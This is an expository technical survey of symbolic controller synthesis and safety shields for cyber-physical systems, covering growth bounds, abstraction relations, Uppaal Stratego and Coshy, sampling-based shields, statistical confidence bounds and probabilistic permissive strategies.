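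### Enclosing the successors of a cell

Most of the difficulty is in determining the finite model's transitions, because the exact set of successors generally can't be computed. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) points to many tools that instead compute a larger set that contains it.

A *growth bound* needs only one simulated run for each cell and action. Suppose the state follows a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), and a disturbance can change the rate of the i-th variable by at most wᵢ. Let c be the centre of a cell and r the list of its half-widths. The program simulates the undisturbed run from c, which ends at some point c′ after time τ. A growth bound β guarantees that every disturbed run that starts within r of c ends within β(r) of c′, in each variable separately. The box c′ ± β(r) therefore contains all successors. *Optimized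 State Space Grids for Abstractions* (2017) uses growth bounds to build abstractions, and the standard explicit formula is

β(r) = e^(Lτ) r + ∫₀^τ e^(Ls) w ds.

The matrix L limits how fast two runs can separate. Its diagonal entries Lᵢᵢ are upper bounds on ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ, and its other entries Lᵢⱼ are upper bounds on the absolute value of ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. These bounds must hold wherever the runs might go during the period. The first term of the formula stretches the cell, and the second adds up the effect of the disturbance. With a single variable, the gap e between two runs grows at a rate of at most Le + w, and solving e′ = Le + w gives the formula. If L is negative, the runs approach each other and the cell shrinks.

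For a cart whose controller sets its acceleration with an error of at most 0.2 m/s², the formula gives a half-width of r_x + τr_v + 0.1τ² for the position and r_v + 0.2τ for the speed. If a cell is 2 cm by 0.1 m/s and the period τ is 0.1 s, the smallest box that contains all the successors is 3.2 cm by 0.14 m/s.

The formula does much worse when the state rotates, because the absolute values in L remove the opposite signs that produce the rotation. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, a point circles an obstacle, following x′ = y and y′ = −x, with a control period of 1.2. A square cell of width 1 keeps its size as it turns, and a box with half-width 0.65 is enough to enclose it at the end of the period. The growth bound gives a half-width of 0.5e^1.2, about 1.66, as if the cell had expanded in all directions.

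Tighter enclosures take more work. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* (2015) replaces the system near each cell with a linear one and adds a bound on the resulting error. Reissig's *Computing abstractions of nonlinear systems* (2009) encloses the successors in polyhedra, which can fit a slanted set more closely than a box can. His method relies on the reachable set being convex when the time step is short enough.

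Interval methods carry out every arithmetic operation on intervals, so that each result contains all possible values. A program that puts a new box around the state after every step accumulates unnecessary width. For the circling point, each period multiplies the width by 1.29, so after ten periods the box is 13 times as wide as the cell, while the true set has not grown at all. A *Taylor model* avoids most of this by keeping the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a small interval for the remainder. From a start at (x, y), the first coordinate after time t is

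x + yt − xt²/2 − yt³/6, with an error of at most 2.83 × t⁴/24

for any start in the square from −2 to 2. At t = 1.2 the error bound is 0.24, but at t = 0.1 it is only about 0.00001. A program can therefore take twelve short steps, pass the polynomial from one to the next, and draw a box only at the end of the control period.

Choosing the control period involves a different trade-off. A long period makes the controller react late and gives nearby runs more time to separate, while a short one makes the program round the successors outwards to whole cells more often. For example, if a car moves away from a wall by 10 centimetres per period and the cells are a metre wide, the model includes a run in which the car stays in the first cell for ever. An enclosure at time τ also does not cover the moments before τ, so a guarantee for all times needs an enclosure of the whole path between decisions.

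### What the controller has to know

A safe strategy on the cells is useful only if a controller can carry it out on the real system. Several relations between the system and the model guarantee this, and they differ in how much information the controller needs.

An *approximate bisimulation* with precision ε pairs real states x with model states q that are at most ε away. For every move from either state in a pair, the other must have a move such that the two successors also form a pair. For example, a system that moves from x to 0.5x + u under input u can be modelled using the multiples of 0.1 as states. The model moves from q to the multiple of 0.1 nearest to 0.5q + u, with a rounding error of at most 0.05. If x and q are at most ε apart, their successors under the same input are at most 0.5ε + 0.05 apart, which is at most ε when ε is at least 0.1.

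This model has one successor for each state and action, and it can prove either that a safe strategy exists or that none does. A strategy that keeps q between −0.9 and 0.9 also keeps x between −1 and 1. If no strategy can keep q between −1.1 and 1.1, then none can keep x between −1 and 1. The grid models described so far cannot prove that no safe strategy exists.

The construction depends on the factor 0.5, which brings any two runs closer together if they receive the same actions. With a factor of 1.5, the successors could be 1.5ε + 0.05 apart, which is more than ε for every ε. *Symbolic models for nonlinear control systems without stability assumptions* (Zamani, Pola, Mazo and Tabuada, 2010) drops the stability requirement and assumes only that the gap between two runs stays bounded over any finite time. This weaker assumption gives relations in one direction only, so a strategy found on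 the model works on the real system, but failing to find one does not prove that the real system has none.

An approximate bisimulation also requires the controller to contain the model. In the example, x = 0.2 is related to q = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the strategy may assign a different action to each. The controller cannot take the nearest q at each step, because that q may lie outside the set that the strategy keeps safe. It has to keep track of one q and use the model to update it. Reissig and colleagues point out that a model may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

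They raise a second problem with the wider family of *alternating simulation relations*. Suppose a robot is in one of two rooms, and the door to the corridor is on the left in one room and on the right in the other. The model merges the rooms into a single state with an action "leave". This model satisfies an alternating simulation relation, because each room has a real action that corresponds to "leave". But a controller that receives only the merged state cannot determine which way to send the robot.

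Feedback refinement relations are a special case of alternating simulations, as *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* explains, and they exclude both problems. Let Q(x) be the set of cells that the sensor may report in state x, and let F and F̂ give the successors in the system and the model. The condition that the model must include all real successors then means that, for every cell q in Q(x) and every action u available in q,

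Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F̂(q, u).

The system and the model use the same action u, so the controller never has to translate "leave" into left or right. The model must also include every cell that the sensor might report next, whereas an alternating simulation requires only one. The controller therefore needs neither memory of the model nor an exact measurement. It reads the current cell and looks up an action, as in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017), which uses the relation "x lies in cell q".

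This simplicity requires extra transitions. The model with factor 0.5 had one successor per action, but a feedback refinement relation must let the opponent choose among all the cells that the enclosure touches.

### Safe first, then efficient

Uppaal Stratego, a tool from Aalborg University, combines game solving with machine learning. The user describes a system with clocks, moves the controller chooses, moves the environment makes at random, and costs. *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games* (Larsen, 2019) describes a two-stage workflow.

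In the first stage, the tool drops the probabilities and costs. An opponent may then choose any move that was random, however unlikely. The result is a timed game, and the solver Uppaal Tiga computes its most permissive safe strategy. In the second stage, the tool restores the probabilities and costs, and reinforcement learning looks for a low-cost strategy that uses only the actions allowed by the first. The learned strategy may not be the best, but it cannot choose an unsafe action.

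A small example on the UPPAAL website shows the effect of each stage. A traveller has to arrive within 60 minutes. The bicycle takes 42 to 45 minutes. The car usually takes 20 minutes, but with probability 1/11 it gets stuck in traffic and can take up to 140. The train takes up to 35 minutes after a short wait, but the railway cancels one train in eleven. The deadline is a safety property, and a state is unsafe if 60 minutes have passed and the traveller has not arrived.

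| Strategy | Mean trip in minutes | Arrival within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 28 | about 97% |
| Random choices among the safe ones | 33 | certain |
| Fastest, without the safety stage | 15.4 | about 94% |
| Fastest among the safe ones | 22.4 | certain |

The fastest strategy takes the car and is sometimes late. The fastest safe strategy tries the train and goes back for the bicycle if necessary. This strategy is quicker than choosing at random, even though random choices may use the car.

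In another example, two farm robots share a road and must never occupy the same segment at the same time. Larsen (2022), in *Synthesis of Safe and Optimal Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports an average reward of 339 when the robots choose at random among the safe actions, and 969 after learning within the same restrictions.

### Keeping a distance of five metres

Larsen, Marius Mikučionis and Jakob Taankvist applied this workflow to adaptive cruise control in 2015. One car, Ego, follows another, Front. Ego should follow as closely as it can but must always stay at least five metres behind. Both can drive at up to 20 m/s forwards and 10 m/s backwards, and each accelerates at −2, 0 or 2 m/s². Once a second, Ego chooses its acceleration without knowing what Front will choose. Ego's sensor reaches 200 metres.

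The discretisation fits this system unusually well. Acceleration is constant within each second, so the distance changes by exactly the average of the relative speeds at the start and end of that second. If the distance and speeds start as whole numbers, they are whole numbers at every decision, so the integer model is exact at those moments and its game contains no impossible moves.

However, the cars can be closer during the second between two decisions than at either end of it. Suppose Ego is approaching Front at 2 m/s when Ego brakes and Front speeds up. After one second the distance is the same as before, but halfway through it was half a metre less. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that also covers these moments. It replaces each continuous variable with a lower and an upper bound, and a numerical method with a proven error limit ensures that the true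 value lies between them throughout the second. Rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up to whole numbers makes the model a finite game again.

The results on the UPPAAL website show what each stage contributes. With random driving, the probability of coming too close within 100 seconds is about 85 per cent. The safe strategy rules this out but lets Ego fall far behind or even reverse. When Ego chooses randomly among the actions this strategy allows, the average distance is 138 metres. Learning within the safe strategy reduces the average to 24 metres.

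The tool prints the learned strategy as a list of 5,931,154 entries, of which only 304,752 involve an actual decision. Without the protection between decisions, the list would have 1,790,034 entries. Ashok and colleagues compressed the strategy into a decision tree with 2,713 nodes, small enough for the computer in a car. To shorten such a tree further, they start from the permissive safe strategy and keep an action in a branch only if it is safe in every situation the branch covers. The usual machine-learning method keeps the action that suits most cases, which could be dangerous in the others.

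They also wrote a much shorter rule by hand, with 25 nodes. The rule assumes that Front will brake as hard as possible until it is reversing at full speed. Ego accelerates for the next second if braking from then on would still keep the cars more than five metres apart. Otherwise it keeps its speed if that passes the same test, and brakes if it doesn't. When both cars are driving at 10 m/s, for example, Ego may accelerate if the distance is more than 47 metres and keep its speed if it is more than 25. An engineer can check this reasoning on paper, but could hardly check a list of six million entries that way. However, someone has to think of the rule first, while the synthesis produced its list without needing one.

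### A circle on a square grid

The cruise-control model fits its grid because the cars' distances and speeds are always whole numbers. The main objection to grids is based on the circling point, for which Brorholt and colleagues found that a grid of width 1 certifies no cell. The point keeps a constant distance from the centre of a square that extends from −2 to 2 in each direction, and we can take the obstacle to have a radius of 0.8.

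The obstacle touches the four central cells, so the program marks them as unsafe. In each period, a state (x, y) moves to about (0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y). The state (1.02, 0.1) moves to (0.46, −0.91), which is outside the obstacle but inside a central cell. The first round therefore removes the cell containing (1.02, 0.1) and, for similar reasons, the other seven cells that share an edge with a central cell. The second round removes the four corner cells. For instance, (1.1, 1.1) moves to (1.42, −0.63), in a cell that the first round removed.

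In the model, a run can go from the corner cell to the side cell and then to the centre, but no real run does this. The state that arrives in the side cell is 1.56 from the centre, while the state that leaves it for the central cell is only about 1 from the centre. The model represents both states by the same cell, so it lets a run jump from one to the other. Such *spurious* behaviour can have two causes. One is a loose enclosure, which adds arrows that no state follows, and a better enclosure removes them. The other, which applies here, is joining arrows that belong to different states. Each arrow is correct for some state, so better enclosures cannot remove the error.

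For this rotation, no finite grid of squares can certify any region within 2 units of the centre, although Brorholt and his co-authors remark that a finer grid could still work because their model checks safety only at the decision times. If a grid did certify such a region, every certified state would move to a certified state at the same distance from the centre, so the rotation would carry the region into itself. Rotation preserves area, so the region would have to coincide with its image, apart from a set of zero area. Since 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, repeated rotations come arbitrarily close to every angle, so the region would have to look the same from every angle. It would therefore consist of complete rings around the obstacle, but finitely many squares cannot form the curved inner edge of a ring.

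Defenders of grids can fairly reply that few real systems are free of disturbances, and that a guarantee has little practical value if the smallest disturbance destroys it. Suppose a disturbance can move the point by 0.001 in each period. By always pushing inwards, it can bring the point from a distance of 2 to the obstacle in 1,200 periods, whatever the controller does. No state is then safe, and the grid gives the right answer. A jump within a cell has the same effect as a disturbance, so a grid can certify only safety that has some margin.

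This reply does not help when a margin exists but is smaller than the errors of the finest grid that is practical to compute. If the controller can push the point outwards only a little, the cells must be small enough for that push to exceed the jumps, and halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ in a system with n variables. A grid in polar coordinates solves the problem for the circle, but someone has to find suitable coordinates for each system.

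### A robot arm with a certificate

Because of this growth, designers of symbolic controllers look for models with few variables. *CSymPlan* (Narendra, Saini and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm with seven joints. The angles and speeds of the joints make 14 variables, and even ten intervals for each would give 100 trillion cells. The paper instead models only the position and velocity of the arm's tip, which takes six variables. A lower-level controller calculates the torques that give the tip a chosen acceleration. The model then has the form of the cart above, in three dimensions, and treats the remaining errors as a bounded disturbance. The task is to reach a goal without entering a safety zone around any obstacle.

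For a fixed scene, computing the transitions took 75 seconds and solving the game took 215 seconds. After that, choosing an action took about 0.05 milliseconds. In simulations with random starts, goals and obstacles, the arm always reached the goal without a safety violation. A conventional planner, which finds a path and then has the arm track it, took 6.2 seconds to plan, but it succeeded in 76 per cent of trials and violated the safety limits in 10 per cent.

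A second version handles changing scenes. A depth camera updates the map of obstacles ten times a second, and the program solves the game again on the same arrows for a limited number of steps, taking 0.15 seconds on average. On the real arm, 27 of 30 trials reached the goal and the other three stopped without a collision. The preprint calls these figures "representative". Thirty trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of almost 10 per cent, so stronger confidence has to come from the proof.

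Narendra and colleagues list the conditions of that proof. The proof covers the tip and the tool but not the rest of the arm, so the elbow could still hit something. It requires that the real acceleration never deviate from the chosen one by more than a bound they estimated from recorded motions. The obstacles must also stay where the map shows them until the next update. The changing-scene version plans several actions ahead for predicted states and uses each one if the measured state is close enough to the prediction, which is sound only if the synthesis allowed for that tolerance. If the program finds no certified action, the arm holds its position, and the certificate does not cover an obstacle that moves into the arm.

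## The case for sampling the dynamics and testing the result

A program can enclose all the successors of a cell only if it has equations whose solutions it can bound. Engineers often have only a simulator, which mixes differential equations with sudden jumps, random events and ordinary code, and computes one run at a time. Brorholt, Larsen, Christian Schilling and colleagues at Aalborg University consider rigorous enclosure too slow or impossible for many such systems. In 2023 they proposed keeping the grid and the game but finding the arrows by simulation. This produces a *shield*, a permissive strategy that limits the actions of a learning agent. They then test the shield in many simulated runs and calculate how often it could still fail.

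### Arrows from simulated runs

The program does the same for every cell and action:

1. It spreads n points evenly along each dimension of the cell, which makes nᵏ points for a system with k variables.
2. From each point, it applies the action and simulates one control period.
3. It draws an arrow to every cell in which a simulation ends.

The fixpoint procedure then solves the game on these arrows, and the resulting table of allowed actions is the shield. An engineer can apply the shield from the start of training or add it afterwards.

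One simulation shows only one outcome of a random event. Brorholt and colleagues therefore either treat the random quantity as a further dimension and spread points along it too, or simulate only its worst value, if they know it. For example, the ball keeps between 85 and 97 per cent of its speed when it bounces, and the worst case is keeping only 85 per cent.

On the earlier one-dimensional system, sampling the ends of each cell with the two extreme disturbances finds every arrow. In two dimensions, sampling can miss an arrow even if the motion is a simple rotation. In one period, the circling point's rotation turns the cell with both coordinates between 0 and 1 into a tilted square. A small triangle, about 0.7 per cent of the square's area, lies in the original cell's right-hand neighbour. If the sample points are evenly spaced from edge to edge, two or three per dimension miss the triangle.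 With four per dimension, the point (1/3, 1) moves to about (1.05, 0.05), which reveals the arrow.

Every arrow the program draws is real, because a simulation followed it, but the program may miss other real arrows, so the proof by induction over cells no longer holds. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their shield is therefore not guaranteed to be safe. They argue that it works in practice because the sampled arrows can be made accurate and a game on cells is often robust to small errors. A missing arrow matters only if it leads out of K, the set of certified cells. Simulations that miss a cell often reach its neighbours, and away from the edge of K, a cell and its neighbours are usually either all certified or all rejected.

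The researchers drew 100 million random states of the ball, applied a random action to each and checked whether the table of arrows contained the step that followed. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it did more than 99 per cent of the time. A two-minute run has 1,200 decisions, so an error rate just under 1 per cent would mean an average of almost 12 unforeseen steps per run. This measurement doesn't show where those steps lead, or therefore whether any of them is dangerous.

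### Nineteen minutes or forty-one hours

The main experiment compares sampling with JuliaReach, a tool that encloses the successors rigorously. To test each sampled shield, Brorholt and colleagues simulated a million runs in which an agent chose its actions at random and the shield replaced any action it did not allow. A run was unsafe if the ball came to rest.

| Cell width | Method | Time to build the shield | Result |
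|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, 4 points | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | Sampling, 8 points | 4 min 2 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.02 | Sampling, 16 points | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, 2 points | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, 4 points | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, 8 points | 27 min 21 s | no unsafe run |
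| 0.01 | Sampling, 16 points | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state rejected |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

The first row shows a false acceptance, which the test caught and a conservative method would have ruled out. At width 0.01, the grid has 3.6 million cells and there are two actions, so sampling four points per dimension takes about 115 million short simulations. JuliaReach computes about 7 million enclosures, but each covers a tenth of a second in a hundred small steps and takes about 0.02 seconds to compute.

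The JuliaReach results also show that a loose enclosure can make the analysis fail. With the coarser time step, JuliaReach ran for a day and then rejected the initial state. At width 0.02 it could not prove that a safe strategy exists, although sampling at that width produced a shield in about two minutes that passed the test. The ball moves by linear equations between bounces, which suits JuliaReach, so the gap in speed would probably be wider for nonlinear systems.

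Still, JuliaReach did produce a proof. The two shields at width 0.01 largely agree, though JuliaReach's is slightly more conservative. A manufacturer that installs the same controller in thousands of machines could well find it worthwhile to run a 41-hour computation once for a guarantee. The argument for sampling is stronger if the model changes often or has more variables.

Brorholt and colleagues also applied sampling to two industrial systems. One is a power converter that raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of the target. The other is an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption varies in a 20-second cycle, with random deviations.

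| System | Cell width | Cells | Points per dimension | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 or 4 | 1 min 50 s or 3 min 30 s | initial state rejected |
| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 2 to 4 | 4 to 18 min | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 0.01 | 7 million | 2 to 4 | 16 min to 1 h 19 min | no unsafe run |
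| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | initial state rejected |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 to 4 | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run |

For the converter at width 0.05, sampling two points per dimension gives a shield that passes a million runs, but sampling three or four gives no shield for the initial state. The extra points must have revealed transitions that let the opponent win, and the two-point shield exists only because its samples missed them. Those transitions are real, so a rigorous method would also reject the initial state on this grid.

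It may still be safe. An opponent on a coarse grid can join arrows that belong to different states, as in the circle example, and the finer grids yield shields for the converter. Missing arrows can therefore offset some of the grid's excessive conservatism. But they can also hide a real danger, and in this case only the test gives evidence of which happened.

### What a million clean runs prove

If a strategy fails with probability p on each run, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. This falls to 1 per cent when pN = ln 100, or about 4.6. If all N runs succeed, p is therefore at most about 4.6/N with 99 per cent confidence. This confidence level means that a strategy with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 1 per cent of the time.

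A million clean runs support a success rate of at least 99.9995 per cent, the figure Brorholt and colleagues give for the converter and the pump. They give 99.9999 per cent for the ball, but that would take about 4.6 million clean runs, so it is probably a slip.

The bound applies to runs of limited length. At 4.6 failures per million two-minute runs, a ball in constant play would come to rest about once in ten months.

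Even this simple calculation is easy to get wrong. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, found that many tools use methods whose results are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. After a million runs without a failure, the textbook interval based on the normal distribution has zero width, as if failure were impossible. The paper recommends the *Clopper–Pearson interval*, which reaches the stated confidence whatever the true probability. This interval splits the permitted error between its two ends, so with no failures its upper end is about 5.3/N instead of 4.6/N. The older Okamoto bound is also sound, but after a million runs without a failure it would only limit the failure rate to 0.16 per cent, about 300 times the Clopper–Pearson limit.

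All these methods assume that the runs come from one fixed random process. A different strategy makes a different process, so the test results don't directly apply to it. The million runs tested only one of the infinitely many strategies the shield allows, that of an agent choosing at random. Brorholt and colleagues chose this agent because, they argue, a trained one may have learned to act safely most of the time and would then challenge the shield less.

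That makes sense if training punished the agent for failures. It is less convincing for an agent that trains inside the shield and learns only to save effort. Suppose a fault in the shield shows up only if the agent picks a particular one of two actions at each of twenty consecutive decisions. A random agent will do this about once in a million attempts, but an optimised agent will do it every time if those actions take the least effort. In the ball example, the action that takes the least effort is not to hit, and twenty decisions take two seconds. An agent that saves hits will let the ball lose as much energy as the shield permits, so it will spend much of its time near the edge of the certified set, where a missing arrow matters most.

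The remedy is to test the agent that will be used. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) did this for the ball in *UPPAAL COSHY*. Their trained agent needed about 35 hits in two minutes and completed 10,000 runs without a failure. The tool reports a failure rate between 0 and 0.00053, where the upper limit is the Clopper–Pearson bound of 5.3/N for N = 10,000 runs. Anyone who retrains the agent has to repeat the test.

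Trying one shield after another until one passes also weakens the result. If an engineer tests twenty shields that each fail slightly more often than the bound allows, the chance that at least one passes is about 18 per cent. Dividing the permitted error of 1 per cent by twenty corrects for this, and raises the bound only from 4.6/N to 7.6/N.

### Choices in Uppaal Coshy

Uppaal Coshy uses sampling to build shields for models in the Uppaal language, including those that call C code. The user lists the relevant variables, with bounds and a number of cells for each. Coshy then runs the simulations, solves the game and can pass the shield to Uppaal Stratego for learning. A companion algorithm compresses the shield into a decision tree. Coshy makes several further approximations so that it can handle this many kinds of model automatically.

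To decide which cells are safe to begin with, Coshy checks only the sample points, so it can overlook a small unsafe area between those points. The check is exact if the model marks failure with a separate discrete state, as the ball model does with a state named "Stop".

For random outcomes, the 2023 experiments relied on someone who knew the model to spread points along the random quantity or name its worst value. Brorholt and colleagues found it difficult to detect randomness automatically in Uppaal models, so Coshy draws outcomes at random, m times from each sample point. This also works for distributions without upper or lower limits, but it can miss rare outcomes.

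For a random-walk model, the researchers used 16 points per cell and m = 20, or 320 simulations for each cell and action. If an outcome has a probability of 1 per cent, all 320 miss it about 4 per cent of the time. With 40,000 cells and two actions, about 3,200 arrows would be missing if every combination had such an outcome. For the ball, they used nine points and m = 1. A ball that lands at 5 metres per second rebounds at between 4.25 and 4.85, which spans 30 cells of width 0.02, but nine simulations can reach at most nine cells. Raising m reduces the gaps but increases the running time proportionally.

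Users can leave variables out of the grid to reduce the number of cells. A simulation needs a value for every variable, so Coshy sets each omitted variable to its value in the initial state. This is harmless for a variable that only adds up costs, or for a clock that is always zero when the controller acts. Otherwise it can make the shield unsound. In one of the tool's examples, the outflow of a water tank changes periodically. If the user left out time, every simulation would start with the initial outflow, and the shield might let the tank run dry when the outflow is higher.

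The ball also has no obvious maximum height or speed, so it may leave any grid the user draws. Coshy represents everything outside the grid as one extra cell that the system can never leave. By default, Coshy stops with an error if a simulation reaches that cell. The user can instead make the conservative choice and declare the cell unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hits that would make the ball too fast for the grid.

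Declaring states outside the grid safe gives a more permissive shield, and the worked example with the ball does this. In the model, a ball that leaves the grid then stays safe forever, whereas a real ball soon falls back. This does little harm in the example because the ball leaves the grid only when it has plenty of energy, but another system might leave the grid and then become unsafe. Coshy can also decide whether the outside is safe by sampling some states there, but, as usual with sampling, it may miss an unsafe state between the samples.

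The four shields in the benchmark, for the ball, the converter, the random walk and the water tank, took between a tenth of a second and 24 minutes to build, and none failed in 10,000 runs. Brorholt and colleagues report them as at least 99.47 per cent safe, but 10,000 runs without a failure support 99.947 per cent, so the printed figure seems to be missing a 9.

### Separate data for finding and certifying

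Without a simulator, the finite model has to come from recorded transitions of the real system. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys methods that build such models with *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantees, which generally limit the probability that an error exceeds a stated size. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) combines counts of observed transitions with enclosures of the reachable states to account for the gaps between samples, so its confidence guarantee holds uniformly over each cell. Some methods require no knowledge of the system beyond a Lipschitz constant, according to *DARSY* (2026), which presents a general software tool for this kind of work.

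A confidence bound for a set of states fixed in advance does not apply to a set that a search chose because it looked safe in the same data. Such a search favours sets that look safe by luck. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one dataset to grow a candidate set and an independent one to certify it.

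The goal is to find a set Ω such that, from every state in Ω, some strategy can keep the system inside Ω for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Let Q(Ω) be the set of states in Ω from which this is possible. Ω qualifies if Q(Ω) = Ω. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, the program computes a cautious estimate Q̃(Ω). For any Ω fixed in advance, Q̃(Ω) lies inside Q(Ω) with probability at least η. To compute it, the program works backwards from the last step. At each step it uses regression to estimate the probability of staying inside Ω, then subtracts a margin that is larger where data are sparse.

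The growing phase starts with all permitted states and replaces Ω by Q̃(Ω) until nothing changes. The program then computes Q̃(Ω) for the resulting candidate Ω again, using the certification data, and accepts the candidate if every state of Ω is in Q̃(Ω). The certification data was not used to choose the candidate, so the bound for fixed sets applies, and Q̃(Ω) lies inside Q(Ω) with probability at least η. In that case, an accepted Ω also lies inside Q(Ω). Since Q(Ω) is a subset of Ω by definition, the two are equal.

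Splitting the data thus restores the guarantee that a faulty candidate passes with probability at most 1 − η. This does not mean that an accepted set is sound with probability η, because if the growing phase produced only faulty candidates, every accepted set would be faulty. Each new candidate also needs fresh certification data, and the risks add up. Ten certifications at 99 per cent confidence leave up to a 10 per cent chance that at least one faulty set passes.

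For N = 1, the certificate covers every agent that keeps to the allowed actions, whereas a test with a random agent cannot cover them all. Each allowed action keeps the system in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. The risks accumulate over steps, so with ε = 0.01 the guarantee for 100 steps is only about 37 per cent. For larger N, the guarantee covers the whole period, but an agent can no longer combine allowed actions freely from step to step.

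The certification data must be independent of the data used for learning. Hashimoto and colleagues ask for fresh starts, separate random seeds and a fixed strategy for collecting the certification data. Splitting one learner's records in half is not enough, because the learner's later actions depend on what happened earlier. The N backward steps of the estimate also need independent datasets.

The proof also assumes a *linear MDP*. For every set A of next states, the probability of moving from x into A under action u must have the form

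P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u)·ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)·ν_d(A),

where the d functions φ are known and only the weights ν are unknown. The number of actions must be finite, and each φ must have a known Lipschitz constant L in the state. For continuous states, the program computes its estimates only at the points of a lattice and subtracts a further margin of d·L·δ, where δ bounds the distance from any state to its nearest lattice point. This is the same kind of correction that repaired the finite check of g(y, w).

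Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated car that has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley while its position and speed stay within limits. Without the shield, 9 of 30 training runs were free of violations and 23 reached the goal. With the shield, all 30 runs were free of violations for both a neural-network learner and a simpler linear one. The neural network reached the goal in 28 of these runs and the linear learner in 20.

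The theorem doesn't explain this success. The car's motion is deterministic, so the probability of landing in a given region can jump from 0 to 1 as the starting state crosses a line, but a linear MDP with Lipschitz functions allows only gradual changes. The researchers also set the confidence margin with a tuning parameter, which they distinguish from the theoretical confidence level. With the experiment's 108 functions and 6,000 lattice points, the full lattice margin would exceed 5 even on a favourable count. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the theorem would certify no states at that resolution.

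## The case for limiting the probability of failure

The certificates of Hashimoto and colleagues allow a small probability of failure at each step. For many systems, no strategy can guarantee more. In the one-dimensional system next x = 1.5x + u + w, with the safe range [−1, 1], if w follows a normal distribution instead of staying between −0.1 and 0.1, it can be arbitrarily large, so every push leaves some probability that x jumps out of the range. The controllable set is therefore empty, and a conservative grid correctly certifies nothing. If the system runs for ever, x leaves the range with probability 1 under every strategy, as Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* for additive noise of this kind.

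If an engineer keeps using worst-case methods by assuming that disturbances never exceed ±0.1, the resulting certificate only limits the probability of failure, and it does so at a level nobody chose. For example, if w has a standard deviation of 0.03, it exceeds that bound about once in 1,200 steps, so the probability that it does so at least once in 100 steps is about 8 per cent.

Researchers in probabilistic verification explicitly choose to limit the probability of failure. They call a strategy safe if the probability that a run leaves φ, within a stated number of steps or before the task ends, is at most p. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) write that a shield may block most actions if it blocks every action that could lead to failure, however small the probability.

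### Two risks under one limit

A drone has to fly two legs. On each leg it can take a long route, which is safe but adds ten minutes, or a short route, on which it crashes with probability 0.1. The probability of a crash must not exceed 0.1.

| First leg | Second leg | Probability of a crash | Mean delay in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | long | 0 | 20 |
| short | long | 0.1 | 9 |
| long | short | 0.1 | 10 |
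| short | short | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0 |

The second row has a mean delay of 9 minutes because a drone that crashes on the first leg never flies the second.

The first three strategies are safe. A table of allowed actions that includes all three must allow the short route on both legs, so it also allows the fourth strategy, which is unsafe. With zero-risk safety, a single table allowed every safe strategy and no others. Under a limit of 0.1, a safe table can allow the short route on at most one of the two legs. Any such table is an inner approximation, and someone has to choose which one to use.

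Randomisation does not help to describe the set exactly. If the drone takes the short route with probability q₁ on the first leg and q₂ on the second, it is safe when

q₁ + q₂ − 0.1·q₁q₂ ≤ 1.

A table could cap the two probabilities separately, for example at 0.5 each. These caps define a rectangle, but the safe region has a slanting, slightly curved edge, so no rectangle fills it.

The number of candidates grows quickly. Suppose there are 20 legs and each short route carries a risk of 1 per cent. Ten short routes give a total risk of 9.6 per cent and eleven give 10.5 per cent, so under a 10 per cent limit a table can allow the short route on any ten legs, but no more. There are 184,756 ways to choose the ten legs, and none of the resulting tables contains another.

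### Choosing a table

Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, choose between tables by attaching a penalty to each action a table forbids. The designer sets higher penalties for more valuable actions. They call a table a *multi-strategy*, and it is sound if every strategy that follows it meets the requirement. If forbidding the short route carries a penalty of 2 on the first leg and 1 on the second, the best table forbids it on the second.

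The total can be *static*, the sum of the penalties over all states, or *dynamic*, the worst-case expected sum of the penalties over a run. A static total can mislead because a table that makes a large part of the system unreachable may allow every action there at no risk, and so look permissive while leaving the controller little real choice. A dynamic total ignores states that the system cannot reach and gives little weight to those it rarely reaches.

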